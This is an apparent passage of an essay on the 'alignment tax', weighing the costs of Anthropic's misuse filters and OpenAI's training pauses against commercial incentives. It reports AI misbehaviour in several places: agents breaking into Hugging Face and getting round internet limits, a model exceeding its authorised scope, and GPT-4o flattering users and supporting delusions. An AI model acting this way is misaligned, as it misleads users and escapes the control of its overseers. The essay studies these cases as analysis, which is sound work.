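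The episode did make the filters stricter. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic already deliberately blocked some requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It calls this a safety margin and says Fable 5's was much larger than that of any earlier launch.

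False alarms in biology then fell sharply. On 7 August Anthropic retrained the classifier on a more detailed list of harmless uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework mostly went through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecule design still did not. Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. By then flagged requests went to the newer Opus 5, which also reduced the loss from each fallback.

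Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic says in the model's system card that its cybersecurity filters produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but trigger more often than Opus 5's. They also let every customer look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic gave no new figure to compare with the original 5% of sessions, so the overall improvement is hard to judge. The trend is fairly clear in biology but less so in coding, where the filters first got stricter and then looser.

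### Paying in time instead

Anthropic could have avoided most of the false alarms by waiting. It estimated that holding Fable 5 back until the biology filter was much better would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and the improved filter arrived 59 days after the launch. Releasing the model with a broad filter imposed a performance tax on a minority of users instead of a time-to-deployment tax on everyone. A programmer was better off with a model that refused to discuss cells than with no model. A biologist lost little either way because, as the LessWrong commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out, users could still choose Opus 4.8.

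The safeguards against misuse also imposed a development tax. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams.

OpenAI was more open about slowing down for safety. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow work on its next model, Astra, until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI was worried by how good Astra was at hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability, but Astra was not involved.

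Later that month OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It used the time to strengthen its training environments and to monitor more of what models do in them. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "incurred great cost", and reports that the new controls would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training.

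On 1 September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines this as the ability, with suitable tools, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, but gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities. Most customers got the model's other improvements without a long wait, but security firms outside the group did not get the full hacking abilities, which they would have valued most.

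Another pause came in September. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that on 20 September an agent in a training run got round a limit on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training of its most capable models, along with tests and uses that involved tools, without setting a date for resuming. Days later, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

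### What two weeks might be worth

A rough calculation can put the August pause on a scale. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, and the best score on it has been rising by about 14 points a year. Two weeks of that progress is

14 × 2/52 = 0.54 points.

Even half a point can matter because the lead changes hands quickly. The median model that reaches the top of Epoch's index stays there for about seven weeks, during which the frontier typically advances by about 1.9 points. If a company expected to lead for seven weeks but released its model two weeks late, while its rivals kept to their dates, it would lose more than a quarter of its time in the lead.

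This is only an illustration. The release may have slipped by less than two weeks, because OpenAI paused one kind of training on some models and its staff went on with other work. It may also have slipped by more, because the largest run waited longer and work on Astra had slowed separately. The index jumps when companies release models, so no customer was half a point worse off on any particular day. The index also doesn't measure how much a customer would pay for the difference, or how many would switch supplier over it.

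Rivals may not keep to their release dates either. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to be heading for different release schedules as both prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had said a few days earlier that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. If only OpenAI pauses, Anthropic has time to catch up or pull ahead, whereas neither gains an advantage if both pause. This is partly why laboratory leaders were calling for a coordinated slowdown by September.

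The 20% increase in computing might matter more than the pause. If a stage of training would take ten weeks and the company has no spare chips, a 20% overhead on the whole stage adds two weeks. That delay recurs with every model until the monitoring needs less computing, which may well happen, since Anthropic's classifiers became about 30 times cheaper in a year.

It is uncertain what OpenAI gained from this spending. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes throughout training, from the original training text to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning, so nobody can tell how much the pause contributed.

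### Which of these costs are alignment taxes?

One way to decide whether a cost is part of the alignment tax is to ask whether the company would still bear it if its model were perfectly aligned. In Christiano's narrow sense, a perfectly aligned model would do what its user wanted and help a weapon-maker as faithfully as a doctor. The company would still need filters, so their cost is better described as the cost of preventing misuse. Askell and colleagues use a broader definition that includes harmlessness, which makes the same filters part of the alignment tax.

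Neither answer is quite satisfactory. The filters partly make up for training that didn't work well enough. Claude by itself blocked only 14% of disguised requests. If it had blocked 95%, Anthropic would have had much less reason to build a second system to monitor it.

But better training can't always separate harmless requests from dangerous ones, because the two may be word for word the same. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A chemist and a poisoner might ask the same question about that venom, and a model that has only the question can't tell them apart, so the company has to find out who is asking. Anthropic has begun to do this with a verification programme for life scientists, which prevents some false alarms but requires paperwork.

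Anthropic's filter on AI development serves both safety and an ordinary commercial interest. The company said it feared speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards, and also noted that its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models. The losses the filter causes therefore can't all be counted as an alignment tax.

OpenAI's training pauses are closer to the narrow meaning, because they concerned what its own models might do unasked. But it is hard to separate precaution from cleanup here. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. A careless company would have faced that bill too, and perhaps a larger one, so it is a cost of misalignment, not part of the alignment tax. The permanent monitoring is part of the tax, since a company that ignored the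 problem could save the money until something went wrong. OpenAI told reporters that the new controls were not a direct reaction to the break-in, though it had shown how urgent they were.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest case. The unaligned alternative was a real model that OpenAI could have sold. Suppose, using invented figures, that it would have earned $500 million and done $700 million of damage by exceeding its authority, with $200 million of that damage falling on OpenAI through lawsuits and lost customers. OpenAI gives up $300 million by shelving the model, which looks like a heavy tax. But counting the $500 million of damage to others, shelving it saves $200 million overall. In the July break-in, too, part of the damage fell on a company that had not trained the model and had nothing to gain from it.

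## Do customers and competitors reward safety?

A company has more reason to prevent harm to its customers than harm to people who never chose its product. Safety properties differ in which of these groups they protect, so the claim that commercial incentives favour safety is too broad to test as it stands.

For example, suppose a safeguard costs a customer $20 a year in higher prices and slower answers, and prevents $100 of harm. If she would suffer all the harm, she should want the safeguard. If 90% of it would fall on other people, the safeguard is worth only $10 to her, and a supplier that leaves it out offers her a better deal. Even if she would suffer all the harm, she may choose the wrong supplier if she can't tell which products have the safeguard.

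| Safety property | Who suffers without it | Would the buyer notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Not inventing facts | Mostly the buyer | Yes, if someone checks |
| Following instructions | The buyer | Almost at once |
| Agents keeping to their task | The buyer, sometimes outsiders | Usually, once something breaks |
| Not flattering the user | The user and people close to them | Often not, and many enjoy it |
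| Not making sexual images of real people | The people in the images | Only through publicity or the law |
| Refusing to help build weapons | Strangers | No |
| Not deceiving developers in order to gain power | Potentially everyone | No, until it is too late |

Competition should reward the first three properties without much help. InstructGPT improved on the first two, which partly explains why its alignment tax looked so small. People who write about catastrophic risk worry most about the last two, but a customer who pays for them gets almost nothing extra.

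The law can give buyers a reason to care about harm to other people. If a bank's chatbot treats some borrowers unfairly, the bank may have to pay a fine, so it has a reason to buy a fairer one. The buyer and the user may also be different people. An employer that buys an assistant for its staff might want it to give blunt feedback on their work, while the staff might prefer praise.

### GPT-4o becomes a flatterer

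Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It is the hardest property in the table to place because the users it harms may rate it highly. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains model updates with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight OpenAI gives each signal determines what the model learns.

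The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from users, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings have weight w and the main signal has the rest,

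honest score − flattering score = 0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.2 − 0.6w.

The honest answer scores higher than the flattering one as long as the weight w is below one third. It leads by 0.08 at a weight of 20% and trails by 0.1 at 50%. A developer could raise the weight several times without seeing much change and then cross the point where training starts to favour flattery.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who got the update seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and didn't specifically report sycophancy. None of the tests that OpenAI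 used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, although its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's unease. It went with the numbers, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

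VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and supported delusions. OpenAI said the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and was much shorter than the second, which followed three days later. In the first, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. The second account added details of the reward signals and the testers' doubts. In it, OpenAI also promised to treat problems like sycophancy as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.

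The rollback is mixed evidence that the market rewards safety. Public complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the update within days, but customers' own ratings had helped to produce the flattery, and the A/B test had helped to get the update released. The flattery was also so blatant that people joked about it, and customers might not have complained about a model that was only slightly too agreeable.

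### Customers ask for GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older models from ChatGPT, and customers protested. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that some had used their favourite model as a therapist or friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes saying that GPT-4o had helped with the writer's anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reported that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

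This is some evidence that customers will pay for a model that makes them feel good, but it doesn't show that they wanted sycophancy. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April version, so the GPT-4o they wanted back was less flattering than that one. OpenAI (2026) said it brought the model back because some subscribers needed time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. Many were probably also annoyed that a product they paid for had changed overnight.

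The protesters were also a small group by the end. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. The figure probably understates demand, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers and had made its newer models warmer. OpenAI retired the model on 13 February despite a second protest, so it was willing to disappoint its most attached users once there were few of them.

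The protests still influenced the product. OpenAI said the feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let customers adjust warmth and enthusiasm. In the same announcement, it promised to reduce needless refusals and "preachy" answers. There seems to have been no comparable campaign for a ChatGPT that disagreed with users more.

### Do people prefer to be flattered?

Experiments give better evidence than protests, because researchers can decide who gets which model. The best-known experiments are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. The researchers first tested how often AI takes the user's side by giving 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. They chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong.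 On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

In the main experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it over eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers told one version to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and the other to treat it as unjustified. People who talked to the approving version were afterwards about 25% more convinced that they had been right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

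In the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), people also rated the approving version's replies 9% higher in quality, said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions, and trusted it more. The two versions were called "objective" or "fair" about equally often, which suggests that many people didn't realise they were being flattered, and customers who can't detect a fault won't switch suppliers to avoid it.

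The size of the preference is harder to judge, because the comparison was with an AI instructed to disapprove, and most people would like a neutral adviser better than that. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral version. Its 500 participants each described a personal problem and discussed it briefly with three unlabelled AIs, one flattering, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with about 33% if they had chosen at random.

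Most people who chose the flattering model said that it understood them best or was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The preference was fairly strong, but a company could still find plenty of customers among the remaining 45%, particularly for work where useful advice matters more than feeling understood.

OpenAI's plan to let users choose a personality looks less promising after this experiment, since more than half of the participants picked the sycophantic one. Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that giving users a choice is unlikely to be enough and that developers will have to change the models themselves.

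The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks, with those in the AI groups having 12 conversations each. People with the flattering AI found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people with the neutral one. But by the end they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70, though they spent as much time with others as before. The effect is small, but customers are unlikely to blame the chatbot for it, so the market may not discourage flattery.

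Intentions to return may not turn into sales. In the three-week study, people with the flattering AI were about as likely to drop out as people with the other two AIs. The researchers paid everyone to stay, so this is weak evidence about subscriptions. Still, nobody has shown that customers pay longer for a more sycophantic model.

People also seem to reward flattery only up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used system prompts to give GPT-5.4-mini three personalities and compared them with the model's ordinary behaviour. They measured how often each version agreed with a user's stated view, and how often it answered TruthfulQA questions correctly after a user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

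| Version | Agreed with the user's view | Right under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Ordinary model | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Told to flatter heavily | 89.5% | 8.7% |

About 200 people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions, and another 198 used one to get feedback on emails they had written. People rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they didn't rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary model. With around 50 people per version in each study, the researchers could have missed a small difference.

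These results suggest that a developer would gain little by making a typical model more sycophantic, but may lose something by making it less so. In this case, accuracy under pressure rose by 22 percentage points, but satisfaction was lower. The same change would count as an alignment bonus if a company measured performance by accuracy, but as a tax if it used users' ratings. The ratings may matter more to sales of a consumer chatbot, even though people's final emails were equally good whichever version helped them.

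A friendlier manner might reduce this tax. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people read replies in either a warm or a machine-like style. Warmth made critical replies seem more moral and trustworthy, and it reduced the advantage flattering replies had in bringing people back. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites another experiment in which flattery from a very friendly AI lowered trust because people found it insincere. So a company may be able to keep much of the warmth customers like without agreeing with everything they say. Warmth doesn't make flattery harmless, though, since flattering replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiment distorted people's judgement about as much in either style.

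### What business buyers say they want

Businesses have more reason than individuals to check an AI's work, and they often buy for use by other people. Their stated priorities suggest they may reward the first few properties in the table. In July 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 3,003 American managers who influence business decisions. Its report, *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), lists accuracy, security and compliance as their main criteria for choosing AI. Many were also open to changing platforms, so a supplier that did badly on these criteria could lose business.

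Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026*, which polled 306 executives, found that companies planning custom AI put security and integration with their other systems first. In a survey by the analyst firm Futurum, 52% of buyers named expertise as a criterion for choosing a supplier, 51% named data handling and privacy, and 45% named price.

"Security" in such surveys mostly means that the supplier won't leak the buyer's data or let attackers into its systems. A model could keep a client's files secure and still help a stranger make a poison. "Compliance" comes closer to protecting outsiders because it includes laws written for their benefit, but how much it protects them depends on what those laws require.

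A list of criteria also doesn't show what buyers would pay for each. A Harris Poll survey of 600 chief information officers, commissioned by the software company Dataiku, found that 55% had changed AI suppliers, mainly to cut costs. This seems to conflict with Futurum's finding that price came third. One explanation is that buyers first rule out suppliers with poor security and then pick the cheapest of the rest. If so, a supplier must be safe enough to be considered, but it earns nothing extra for exceeding that standard.

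A more useful survey would have buyers choose between pairs of products that differ in price, ability and one safety property at a time. This would show how much more buyers will pay for safety that protects them than for safety that protects other people. For example, managers might pay 5% more for a model that invents fewer facts but nothing extra for one that is harder to misuse.

### Losses after failures

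Another way to test whether the market rewards safety is to look at companies that fail at it. In February 2023, Alphabet lost around $100 billion in market value after an advertisement for its chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error. The fall shows how sensitive investors can be to visible mistakes, although they may also have been worried that Microsoft was ahead. The fall was also brief, and share prices don't measure lost customers.

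The 2026 action against the Grok image tool from Elon Musk's xAI is a better example of harm to third parties. People had used the tool to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. The users got the pictures they wanted, while the people harmed often had no subscription to cancel. The harm had consequences for xAI only because of public anger and the threat of legal penalties.

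That kind of pressure is real, and companies will spend money on prevention if they expect it. But it works only after outsiders have discovered the harm and persuaded a government to act. It protects much less against harm that stays secret or is so large that there is no chance to correct it later.

### Did safety make Anthropic grow?

Anthropic has presented itself as a safety company from the start, and its revenue has grown very quickly, but that growth alone doesn't show that customers reward safety. The venture capital firm a16z reports that Anthropic gained more enterprise customers than any other leading AI developer after May 2025, and that 44% of the enterprises in its survey used Anthropic's models in production. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race* (2026), the survey covered 100 large companies, so the 44% figure has a margin of error of about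 10 percentage points either way.

But Anthropic's models also became much better at programming over the same period, and a16z found that programming accounted for a large part of the gain. Buyers cited better capabilities as a key reason for choosing Anthropic. We can't tell from revenue alone whether customers came for its reputation for safety or its better coding models.

Many companies that buy from Anthropic also use OpenAI, so buying from Anthropic doesn't mean rejecting a less cautious supplier. In a separate panel of about 1,000 companies that a16z cites, around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. These shares add up to about 140%, so at least around 40% of the companies must have used both.

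Safety may still have contributed to the growth indirectly, even though no customer asked for it. People who care about safety may prefer to work for a company known for it, and good researchers make better models. Training a model to follow instructions and admit mistakes could also make it a better programmer.

Changes in policy are a somewhat better test than growth. If customers were paying for Anthropic's stricter promises, some should have left when it loosened them in February 2026. Researchers could check whether customers who had mentioned safety when they signed up left more often than similar customers who hadn't. They would also have to account for new model releases, which could attract more customers than the policy change drove away. The backlash against Fable 5's filters at least shows that some customers object strongly when safety measures get in their way.

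### What companies do when the cost rises

So far, most of the safety measures have been a small enough burden for one company to adopt alone. Stopping development alone is harder, because rivals can keep working in the meantime. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argues that companies in a highly competitive market can't bear significant alignment taxes unless someone enforces the same standards on all of them.

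Anthropic's own policy moved in the direction his argument predicts. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what it will do as its models become more dangerous, used to include a pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in a new version in February 2026. Semafor reported then that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

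This condition makes commercial sense. A company three months ahead can stop for a month and still be first, while one level with its rivals will fall behind. Anthropic can also argue that the world is no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead. But the promise to pause is then weakest when the race is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Outsiders also can't easily check whether the condition is met, since companies keep their best unreleased models secret.

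Later calls were for everyone to slow down together. Employees made one in a July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate on how fast to develop AI, and governments would cooperate internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it.

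Anthropic chose to use outside evaluators, who take up staff time and may find embarrassing problems but needn't delay a product. Slowing down does delay products, and Anthropic proposed to do that only with others. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

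On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary White House accord. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety, but nobody can enforce it in court. It may help with measures each company was willing to take anyway, because each now has some assurance that its rivals will bear similar costs. It helps much less with a pause, where a company has the most to gain by secretly continuing.

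Common standards also affect competitors differently. Leike points out that most of the cost of developing alignment training doesn't depend on the size of the model. A $50 million cost, for example, adds 5% to the price of a $1 billion model and 50% to that of a $100 million one. A large company may therefore support strict standards partly because they hurt its smaller rivals more.

### A tax nobody will pay alone?

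Some people see these calls as evidence that the alignment tax has become too large for any company to bear alone. Others answer that companies already bear it alone, citing OpenAI's training pauses and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Both views can be expressed in terms of a company's expected profit, here with invented figures in billions of dollars.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
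| Company pauses | 8 | 4 |
| Company continues | 10 | 6 |

The company earns $2 billion more by continuing, whatever its rival does. The same is true of the rival, so both continue and earn $6 billion each, although each would have earned $8 billion if both had paused. On the first reading, this is why executives who say the industry should slow down don't slow down much themselves, and why they need an agreement they can rely on.

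Now suppose continuing risks an accident, and the company's own share of the expected damage is $3 billion. Its profit from continuing falls to $7 billion if the rival pauses and $3 billion if the rival doesn't. The company now does better by pausing in both cases, even without an agreement. This is the second reading, and the only change is how much of the harm falls on the company.

The record so far fits both, depending on the size of the pause and the kind of fault. OpenAI paused without waiting for its competitors, and pausing was expensive. But it acted after its own agents had broken out of their limits. Customers would certainly notice if an agent did this to them, so a company has commercial reasons to fix that kind of fault. OpenAI's pauses also lasted weeks or had no stated end, and none has yet shown that a company would give up its place in the market for a year to protect strangers.

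The calls for coordination are ambiguous too. An executive might make one because he fears what his company is building, because his company is ahead and a general slowdown would keep it there, or because he risks nothing by proposing something that rivals are unlikely to accept.

Knowing how companies behave when they are behind would help separate the two readings. If they pause only when they have a comfortable lead, or when their rivals pause too, then they won't accept the alignment tax alone. If a company level with its competitors paused while they carried on, that would be good evidence for the second reading, especially if the danger was to outsiders and no accident or threat of regulation had prompted the pause.

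The companies' internal forecasts would be even more useful. Before a pause, managers presumably estimate how many sales they will lose and how much an accident might cost them. The pause was an alignment tax only if they expected to lose more in sales than the expected cost of an accident. Otherwise it was ordinary business prudence. An auditor could collect these forecasts and publish them after a delay, so that rivals couldn't use them.

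The binding rules each company supports would also be informative. A company that wants to slow down but can't do so alone should welcome an enforceable limit that burdens it as much as its competitors. If it backs only voluntary promises, or rules that mainly burden smaller developers, it probably isn't being stopped by fear of pausing alone.
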